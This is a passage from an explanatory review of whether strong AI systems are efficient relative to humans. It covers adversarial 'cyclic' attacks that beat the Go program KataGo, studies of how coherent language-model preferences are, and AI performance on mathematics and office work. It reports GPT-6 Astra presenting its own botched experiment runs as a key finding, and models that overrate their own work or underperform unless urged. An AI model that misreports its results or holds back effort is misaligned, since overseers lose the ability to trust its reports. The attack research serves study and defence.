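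Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, he chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, and won by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points after again avoiding fights (Seoul Shinmun, *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승*, 2026).

Shin, the best human player, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo in ordinary play, while an expert using the cyclic attack could win even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. Shin's win doesn't show that he could have corrected KataGo's moves, because his head start let him make more mistakes than KataGo and still win.

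He may have noticed one predictable weakness, though. The Live in the Future blog post *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* quotes him as saying that KataGo won't gamble when it is behind. If that is right, a person could suggest a better approach for handicap games, because a program that starts 17 points behind may need to take risks against a fallible opponent.

Some of KataGo's other errors may not count against its efficiency. Its opening books for the 9 by 9 board store evaluations of a huge number of positions. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most lines rated as draws are still rated as draws in the new edition, but some evaluations changed a lot. In those cases, the old or the new evaluation must have been badly wrong, but people may have had no way to tell in which direction.

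There is less evidence from other superhuman systems. Wang and colleagues describe a separate attack on a private copy of AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program whose training method KataGo adapted. The attack won 65% of Go games against the program when it used 800 visits. At that setting, the program played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) tested agents for a digital card game and found that some were closely matched against each other but 28 percentage points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The result comes from one training run per defense, but it suggests that programs can be evenly matched in ordinary play and still differ greatly in how easy they are to exploit.

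*When Actions Disappear* (2026) let an attacker remove some of a self-play agent's options in poker and other small games. In one family of poker games, choosing which options to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as removing them at random in the smallest game, and 4.8 times as much in the largest. This is weaker evidence about superhuman systems, because the agents were not superhuman and a real opponent can't normally remove a player's options.

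Researchers are also making it easier to look for such failures. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't require training an adversary before searching for situations in which a system fails.

### Why self-play left the flaw in place

These results refute the claim that a program that plays far better than humans must be efficient relative to them. They also test a premise of the error-correction argument, that a superhuman system is better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. Amateurs who know the cyclic attack judge the positions it creates better than KataGo does, even though KataGo is much better than any human at judging ordinary positions.

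Yudkowsky's version of the argument is harder to refute with Go programs, because it assumes the system can use any reasoning a person uses. A person can explain in one sentence that the ring is in danger and that capturing the group inside would save it, but KataGo can't take that sentence as input.

Self-play was also unlikely to expose this flaw. If both sides overlook the same danger, neither loses games because of it. If the danger decided only one ordinary game in 10,000, removing the flaw would raise KataGo's win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice in training. But the flaw becomes decisive against an adversary that can produce the same situation in nearly every game.

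In theory, an idealized form of self-play leads to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. KataGo's training did not reach one. Wang and colleagues point to other methods that aim at an equilibrium more directly, including one that has beaten professional poker players. The flaw may therefore come from how people train Go programs rather than being inherent to superhuman skill.

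### How much help people needed

Go players had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses they found. They discovered the cyclic attack by training an adversary, which took about 2,200 days of computing on a single V100, a chip used to train AI systems.

Before that, a forecaster would have had no good reason to bet against KataGo in these positions. Until people learned about this flaw from a machine, KataGo may have been, for practical purposes, efficient relative to them in this respect.

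A system that can study itself could run the same kind of search before its opponents do. But it would have to find every important flaw, because an attacker needs only one. In Go, over the nine rounds of training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. A self-correcting system might therefore have to devote most of its effort to looking for mistakes that had not yet harmed it.

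### Thinking for longer

KataGo loses less often when it searches more. The table shows the adversaries' win rates at two search settings, with visits per move in parentheses.

| KataGo version | Adversary | Less search | More search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | original cyclic attack | 97% (4,096) | 72% (10 million) |
| December 2023 | newer cyclic attack | 65% (4,096) | 27% (65,536) |
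| May 2024 | larger ring | 75% (4,096) | 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | ninth-round adversary | 59% (4,096) | 42% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | fresh adversary | 81% (512) | 4% (4,096) |

Eight times as much search nearly solved the problem against the new adversary, but KataGo still lost most games to the original attack with about 2,400 times as much search. That much search would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

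This is probably because the search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates the ring as safe in all of them, searching more positions mostly repeats the error until the search gets close enough to the capture to detect it. In the chess endings, by contrast, searching a few hundred extra positions usually exposed the mistake.

A more general system could use its extra time on a different method, such as writing a short program that counts the empty points around every group and warns when a large group is running out of them. That would support the view that capable systems correct the errors people can see, but only if the system had some reason to check its first evaluation. KataGo's evaluation gave little reason to check, because it put the chance of winning above 99%.

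### Learning from defeat

KataGo does not change between games, so it can lose in the same way a thousand times in a row. A person would probably suspect a problem after a few losses, and a system with a memory of its past games could also detect one. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses of this kind, which would update a program while its opponents were still learning to exploit it.

But noticing the problem may not be enough to fix it. KataGo's developer knew about the cyclic attack and added examples of it to the training for over a year, but new versions still worked. A novice who has learned to capture the group in the middle can do the same with rings of any size, anywhere on the board. A system that reviews its own losses would become much harder to exploit if its corrections generalized as well as the novice's. If they generalized as poorly as KataGo's, people could keep beating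 it with small variations on the same attack.

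## Do language models become more consistent as they grow more capable?

Unlike KataGo, which plays one game and has one goal, language models answer almost any kind of question, and nobody wrote a goal into them. A forecaster who wants to treat a language model as an optimal agent therefore has to check first whether its choices are consistent. Yudkowsky expects inconsistencies that people can notice to disappear as systems improve, while the hot mess theory predicts that more intelligent systems will be less coherent.

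Three studies of language models seem to disagree, largely because they measured different things. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that preferences become more coherent as models get larger. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found no such trend, though models were usually more coherent when they reasoned before answering. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become less consistent when models reason for longer, and that size has mixed effects.

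### Choosing between pairs of outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues collected 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 language models and asked which event each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders, since a model might favor whichever option came first. The descriptions form 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked only about the ones likely to be most informative.

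They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which allows for some randomness. The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1.0 and 0.4 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 80% of the time.

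No set of utilities would predict a model's choices well if those choices were often circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found that fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. They also drew random sets of three outcomes and checked how often a model's preferences among them were circular. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

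Larger models also came closer to maximizing expected utility when outcomes were uncertain. The researchers measured each model's utility for gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, and compared it with the expected utility calculated from the possible results. The gap was smaller in larger models, including when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, as with the result of an election.

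These findings fit Yudkowsky's prediction, but another result from the same study points the other way. When the models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum later, the larger ones came closer to hyperbolic discounting, which is also common in people. A typical formula is

value today = amount / (1 + k × months of delay).

Suppose k is 0.25. An agent that can have $1,000 now or $1,200 in a month takes the $1,000, because the later payment is worth $960 to it. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth $250 and about $282, so the agent prefers the $1,200. A year later it will prefer the $1,000 again, even though it has learned nothing. Mazeika and colleagues measured discounting only from the present, so they did not observe such reversals, but a model that kept applying the same curve would show them.

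A model's choices can also form a consistent ranking that contradicts what it says elsewhere. The utilities fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly.

### Improving one of the options

Fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is fairly easy. Ajayi and colleagues wanted to know whether the fitted preferences extend to new cases. An agent that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

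They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and made a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the versions, people reviewed them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked that each step was a clear improvement. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed the checks.

Each model then compared every version with the same 30 alternatives, 20 times per pair. For one ladder and one alternative, this gives seven win rates, p₁ to p₇, which record how often the model chose each version. The model passes the strict monotonicity test if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves:

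p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

Here are two possible curves:

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | passes |
| Curve B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.95 | fails |

Curve B fails because the model chose version 5 less often than version 4, although version 5 is better. With 100 ladders and 30 alternatives, each model produces 3,000 curves, and its score is the percentage that pass. These are the scores for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

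| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with size. Mini scored higher than the larger Standard model in both columns. Reasoning raised all three models' scores, and Nano with reasoning scored higher than Standard without it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this.

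The pattern was less clear in other model families. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 76.0% to 80.1%, the highest in the study, but lowered the score of GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, from 79.5% to 70.7%. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters and no reasoning, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning. The reasoning runs also used a different prompt, which told the models to take their time, so the prompt may account for part of the change.

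The test is strict because a single dip anywhere in a curve fails it. If each of the six steps had an independent 95% chance of not lowering the win rate, only about 74% of curves would pass, which is almost exactly Mini's score with reasoning. A model can therefore respond correctly to most improvements and still fail on many curves. On average across all the models, 77% of the curves had a statistically significant upward trend.

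The failures still reveal real conflicts in the models' preferences. When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average, so they could usually recognize the improvement. If a model prefers version 5 to version 4, version 4 to some alternative, and that alternative to version 5, its preferences form a cycle like the fruit trader's, and someone could in principle exploit them with a money pump.

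A flat curve also passes, however, so a high score isn't always a sign of good judgment. A model that chose the alternative every time would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest monotonicity score but the smallest share of curves with a significant upward trend (58%). Reasoning also reduced this share in all three GPT-5.4 models, for example from 82% to 70% in Mini. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from curves that became flat.

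A flat curve can be sensible, since an alternative may be better or worse than all seven versions. But the monotonicity score cannot distinguish a model that has good reasons for making the same choice seven times from one that ignores the improvements.

Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning, the models averaged 89% on outcomes about life and species but 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text, which would be greater on subjects such as freedom and religion. The evidence for this is thin, because only four ladders concerned life and species, three personal freedom and one religion.

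### One ranking or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model may have several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose that each time someone asks a question, a model uses one of these rankings at random:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

The model will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. These majority preferences form a cycle, even though none of the individual rankings contains one.

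To test this, researchers had seven open-weight models compare pairs of items from four sets of 50, judging which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, which joke was funnier, and which person a runaway car should sacrifice. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

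In nearly all the tests, a single ranking with the same kind of random noise for every item could not explain the choices. Mixtures of several rankings often predicted new choices better. These results don't entirely rule out Mazeika and colleagues' formula, which allows some outcomes to have more noise than others. But their formula can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, because in any pair, the outcome with the higher average utility must be chosen more than half the time.

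The estimated number of rankings followed no simple pattern. For the runaway car, it ranged from 1.0 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, but Gemma seemed to use about three rankings for jokes. OLMo 3 7B, a small model, seemed to use almost five for city populations, which have only one correct order, so the different rankings may sometimes come from different ways of guessing rather than from competing values.

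*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also tested whether models choose as if they draw from several rankings of moral principles, and found little evidence that they do. When a model's moral choices were consistent, a single ranking usually explained them. This was true of GPT-5.2, the most consistent model, in 10 of 12 sets of questions, and of no model in all 12. The results depended on the order of the options and on how severe the situations were.

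Similar problems appear when models estimate what someone else wants. If a person would pay $30 for a mug and $50 for a lamp, she should be willing to pay about $20 to exchange the mug for the lamp. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the numbers language models gave when asked for estimates like these. When a model's answers are inconsistent in this way, at least one of its estimates must be wrong, but this doesn't show that the model has conflicting goals.

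### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues did not study preferences. They asked whether a model that gets something wrong gets it wrong in the same way each time. To find out, they ran the same model on the same question repeatedly and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

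error-incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose the right answer is 100, and three models have the same average squared error:

| Answers on repeated attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 102 or 114, equally often | 64 | 36 | 100 | 36% |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly used a version of the formula based on probabilities. Let f(c) be the probability that a model gives to the correct option on one attempt, and let f̄ be an average of its probabilities over all attempts (the average of their logarithms, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1). Then

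E[−log f(c)] = −log f̄(c) + E[KL(f̄ ‖ f)].

The left side is the error. The first term on the right corresponds to squared bias, and the second is the variance, where KL measures how far one attempt's probabilities are from the average. Two other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), real software problems (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. For software problems, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed, to see whether a model kept failing the same ones.

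In every setting, error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding.

The effect of model size was mixed. MMLU questions were grouped by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, and models with up to 32 billion parameters were compared on each group. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but rose slightly on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate in every group, but variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions.

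The researchers got a clearer result from a simpler experiment, in which they trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks came closer to that point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so inconsistency made up a growing share of the remaining error. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

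Variance is easy to reduce by averaging. The researchers collected 320 attempts by o4-mini at each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Averaging n independent attempts divides the variance by n but leaves the bias unchanged, so

error-incoherence = (variance/n) / (bias² + variance/n).

If squared bias and variance are equal at first, averaging 32 attempts reduces error-incoherence from 50% to 3% and removes almost half the total error. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent that has deleted a file can't go back and try 31 other actions.

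### What a share of the error leaves out

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagines a nearly perfect model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model nearly always does what it aims to do, but its error-incoherence is at least 99.9% because almost all of its tiny error is variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of zero. RobertM concludes that a superintelligence that completely dominated humans could count as more "incoherent" than they are.

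One of the paper's authors replied in the same discussion that this confuses how often a model errs with the kind of errors it makes. AI companies work hard to reduce total error but do little to control how much of it is bias. The author would also rather face RobertM's nearly perfect model than one with mostly consistent errors, because any unintended goals RobertM's model pursued would differ between copies and over time.

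Another author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measured quantity. This measure doesn't cover how many errors a model makes, or whether its errors within a single long attempt are consistent with each other. The second omission matters for safety because a model could choose a different harmful plan on each attempt and carry out each one competently, and its errors would still count as inconsistent.

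RobertM also objected to the experiment with small networks. He argued that their bias came from a lack of skill rather than from pursuing the wrong goal, so their rapid improvement is weak evidence about whether a superhuman system would have the right goal. He pointed out that in Gemma 3, another model family the paper tested, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. The author answered that the relation between size and error-incoherence is complex, but that larger models do not reliably make more consistent errors. The researchers have since revised their blog post to separate the two ideas more clearly.

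Another commenter noted that the best strategy is sometimes random. In rock-paper-scissors, an optimal player facing an equally good opponent chooses each move a third of the time. If a researcher treated one of those moves as the right answer, most of this player's "error" would be variance. This limits the measure's use in competitive games or creative work, but it doesn't undermine the results on exam questions and software tests, which have well-defined targets.

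### Does longer reasoning cause inconsistency?

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the rise in error-incoherence. One commenter thought the finding was trivial because everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks. But mistakes can become more frequent without becoming less consistent. A hard question can lead a model to the same tempting wrong answer every time, which would increase bias instead.

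Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty by dividing the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Both halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent. This is better evidence, though it doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the inconsistency. A model may reason for longer because an attempt has already gone wrong. Or a long argument may make many answers look plausible, while a short one can reach only a few.

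The researchers also varied reasoning directly by giving the models larger reasoning budgets. Accuracy improved, and errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which broadly matches what Ajayi and colleagues found when they switched reasoning on. A larger budget can help a model even if its longest attempts are the least reliable. Similarly, people usually do better on a puzzle when they have an hour instead of five minutes, even though someone who uses the whole hour has probably got stuck.

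### Which results bear on acting as if optimal

A model can do well on any one of these measures and badly on another:

- A model that always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A gives the same answers every time, but its preferences form a cycle.
- A model with a perfectly consistent ranking of outcomes may give a different wrong answer each time someone asks it a hard physics question.
- A model may rank 500 outcomes without any cycles and then put an improved version of one of them in the wrong place.

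The preference tests help show whether a forecaster can assign a model a single utility function and predict that it will choose whatever ranks highest. Ajayi and colleagues' test is more useful for this than Mazeika and colleagues' original, because forecasters mostly want to predict choices that nobody has observed yet. It shows that a forecaster can usually count on a model to respond to a large improvement, but often not to a small one.

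Error-incoherence has more to do with efficiency relative to humans, and it may, surprisingly, rise as a model gets closer to efficiency. People can learn to correct a consistent error, as the engineer did with the Monday forecasts, but they can't predict which way a random error will go. As bias shrinks faster than variance, a model's remaining errors become harder to predict, which brings it closer to efficiency even while it remains far from optimal. A person could still improve on a single answer by running the model many times and averaging the answers, but the model's developers could do the same.

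None of this shows that a model acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. Some of their other answers may have had almost the same utility as the top option.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more demanding test. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes such as government policies and saving the lives of people from different countries. These utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if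 the model's entry won. That outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking in one version of the task and near the bottom in the other.

Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the resulting entries 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work.

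Equal quality would not by itself rule out an optimal agent. Suppose an agent values winning at 10 in one version of the task and 2 in the other, values losing at 0, and has no reason to save effort. If it is optimal, it will do its best in both versions. But an optimal agent would also do its best without being urged to, and these models did not, even though winning in the test of urging would have funded treatment at a children's hospital, an outcome they presumably valued.

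The models may not have believed that the sponsor was real. But they didn't ignore the stakes completely. When winning would have funded something harmful, the judges preferred their entries to ones with no outcome attached only 40.5% of the time. The simplest explanation is that the fitted utilities predict how these models answer questions about outcomes, but not what they work toward in other tasks.

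A language model might instead act like an optimal agent for the goal its user sets. In that case, the important question is how reliably it completes the task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents several times on each task and measured how consistently they succeeded or failed. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

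(2p − 1)².

In one study's consistency score, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time gets 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. An agent that always fails gets 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. The study combined consistency with measures of how well agents cope with small changes to a task and how well they predict their own failures. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose considerably, but this combined measure of reliability improved only a little.

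Developers can train models directly for consistency instead of relying on size. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes several projects that do this, for example by teaching models to respond in the same way to prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail. Grace expected this kind of pressure from makers who lose out when their systems are inconsistent. Such training could make future models more coherent than the trends with size suggest, although the paper notes that current models still drift from their usual character during long conversations.

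## Can human experts still improve on the work of the strongest general models?

People can judge a language model's work on a task by the user's goal, whether or not the model has stable goals of its own. The model is instrumentally efficient at the task if no person can find a better way to do it. In late 2026, the strongest general systems met this standard on at least one famous mathematical problem but not in everyday office work.

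### A mathematical problem with a proved optimum

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The ordinary method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix splits into four blocks, which his method treats as the entries of a 2-by-2 matrix, and each block splits again in the same way. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, and the total grows like

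n^(log₂ 7) ≈ n^2.81.

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that methods for multiplying two n × n matrices can reach or come arbitrarily close to in their number of operations. Any such method gives an upper bound on ω, and Strassen's gives a bound of 2.81. Lower bounds are harder to prove because they must hold for every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. The easy lower bound is 2, since any method must produce all n² entries of the answer.

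Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts that the upper bound on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, had fallen to about 2.371 by 2024, while the lower bound had barely moved. Many researchers expected ω to be 2, which Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described as the field's goal. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. In November it released a second proof that ω cannot be lower, so 9/4 is the exact value.

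The November proof works by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could keep using it to shrink a certain kind of computing network. But a separate proof shows that these networks can't shrink below a certain size, so no such method exists.

Here is what the exponents mean for matrices with a million rows, ignoring constant factors:

| Exponent | Source | Operations |
|---|---|---|
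| 3 | ordinary method | 10¹⁸ |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2.371 | best bound by 2024 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, 2026 | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| 2 | what many expected | 10¹² |

OpenAI's result reduces the 2024 figure by a factor of 10^(6 × 0.121), or about five. An exponent of 2 would have reduced it by another factor of 32, but no method can achieve that exponent.

If the goal is the lowest exponent, no better strategy exists for anyone to propose. Adjusting the system's answer toward what specialists expected would have made it worse.

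People did make the result more general and more explicit. OpenAI's October proof covered only the complex numbers. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam soon extended the bound to every field, meaning every number system with ordinary addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) writes the method out as an explicit algorithm.

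The exponent also does not determine which method is best for matrices of a particular size. OpenAI proved that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 2-by-2 matrices, this bound is three, but the true minimum is seven. An older lower bound of roughly 2.5n² is stronger until n reaches about 625. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) noted that even the 3-by-3 case was not fully solved. Engineers may therefore still find faster ways to multiply matrices on real computers, and Maier expects the new exponent to make no difference to practical computing.

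A published success also doesn't show how often a system fails. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten problems, for less than $2,000 each, whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts because of a sign error. No proof checker had verified them, so they could contain errors that a careful reader might catch.

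### Office work at Epoch AI

Most work has no proven optimum, so the practical test is whether people who do the job can improve on the result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave leading models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch graded each result against a list of the requirements it would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

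The first results came out in October 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, added newer models in November:

| Developer | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1: 65% | Claude Fable 5.2: 82% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% |

None of the six models in the November study met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were 17 points apart, even though they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

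Some of the faults were plain errors. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Other faults were closer to matters of taste, and a critic could fairly say that Epoch was grading the models on its own house style. Fable 5.1 had many examples of that style but still drew a cluttered chart, where a human designer drew a simple one.

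In the research tasks, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Nobody had to train an adversary to find these faults, whereas researchers trained one to find weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. The faults are also habits, so a supervisor can plan for them. If a model tends to keep its first attempt, for example, the supervisor can ask for three before looking at any.

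*Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) shows how much a general remedy of this kind can achieve. Separate runs of the same research agent often got stuck at very different scores, and much more computing did not close the gaps. The remedy is to periodically copy the agent into several parallel runs. Each copy keeps the agent's files but starts a fresh conversation, and after a set period the agent continues from the copy with the highest score.

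On 13 long research and engineering tasks, having the agent start afresh now and then beat a single run by 66% and the best of several independent runs by 44%, with the same total compute. A person who knew nothing about the task could therefore have improved the agent's strategy by telling it to do this. That advice stops being useful once developers build restarts into the agent.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This counts against the argument that capable systems correct any error a person can see, because a model that rates its own version higher may not search for the improvement.

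### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 whole freelance projects from 23 categories of work, including architecture, game development and data analysis. Most came from freelancers who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Each project includes a written brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished product. The median project took professionals 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours.

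An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

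Some of the rise to 15.8% may come from better working conditions. In the mid-2026 tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. Agents working alone were too optimistic about their work and rarely examined it critically, so the researchers also added a second agent to criticize it, which improved the results.

A person found a better way to do the 58.7% of projects that Fable 5.2 did not complete to the professional's standard, so the model is not instrumentally efficient on those. Whether it is efficient on the other 41.3% is undecided, because the comparison is with one freelancer's product, often a $200 job, and another professional might still improve on both versions. But freelancers could choose which past jobs to sell, so the human work may be better than average.

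The index also produced a clear example of estimates that people can correct. The researchers built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models, for which people had found a combined automation rate of 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer ones:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | AI judge ÷ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 7.5% |

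The judge ranked the models almost correctly but rated them more than twice as good as they were. Someone who knew this could get much closer to the truth by dividing its figures by about 2.5, as in the last column. But the 2.5 comes from these same two models, and nobody knows whether it would work for the next model.

### Typical researchers and the best of a field

Two studies of AI research seem to have opposite results on whether people can still do better than AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce problems such as deception in another model. Their best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point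 did not help, which is close to what one would expect of an instrumentally efficient system.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) makes a harder comparison. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method, which seems to have come from earlier work, achieved 15% of the paper's gains after adjusting for how much it slowed training.

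These comparisons use very different human baselines. Chen and colleagues compared the best AI methods with what a group of experts could do in a day, while Owen and Bye compared two models with a single paper chosen from everything that human researchers had published. Most human researchers would presumably have failed to invent that paper's technique too. But efficiency relative to all of humanity requires a system to match the best strategy that anyone has, so Owen and Bye's test is more relevant to that standard. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study may well be efficient relative to a typical researcher given eight hours.

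Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, also failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a method based on part of the paper's technique. Fable 5.1 began to implement the technique but stopped after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

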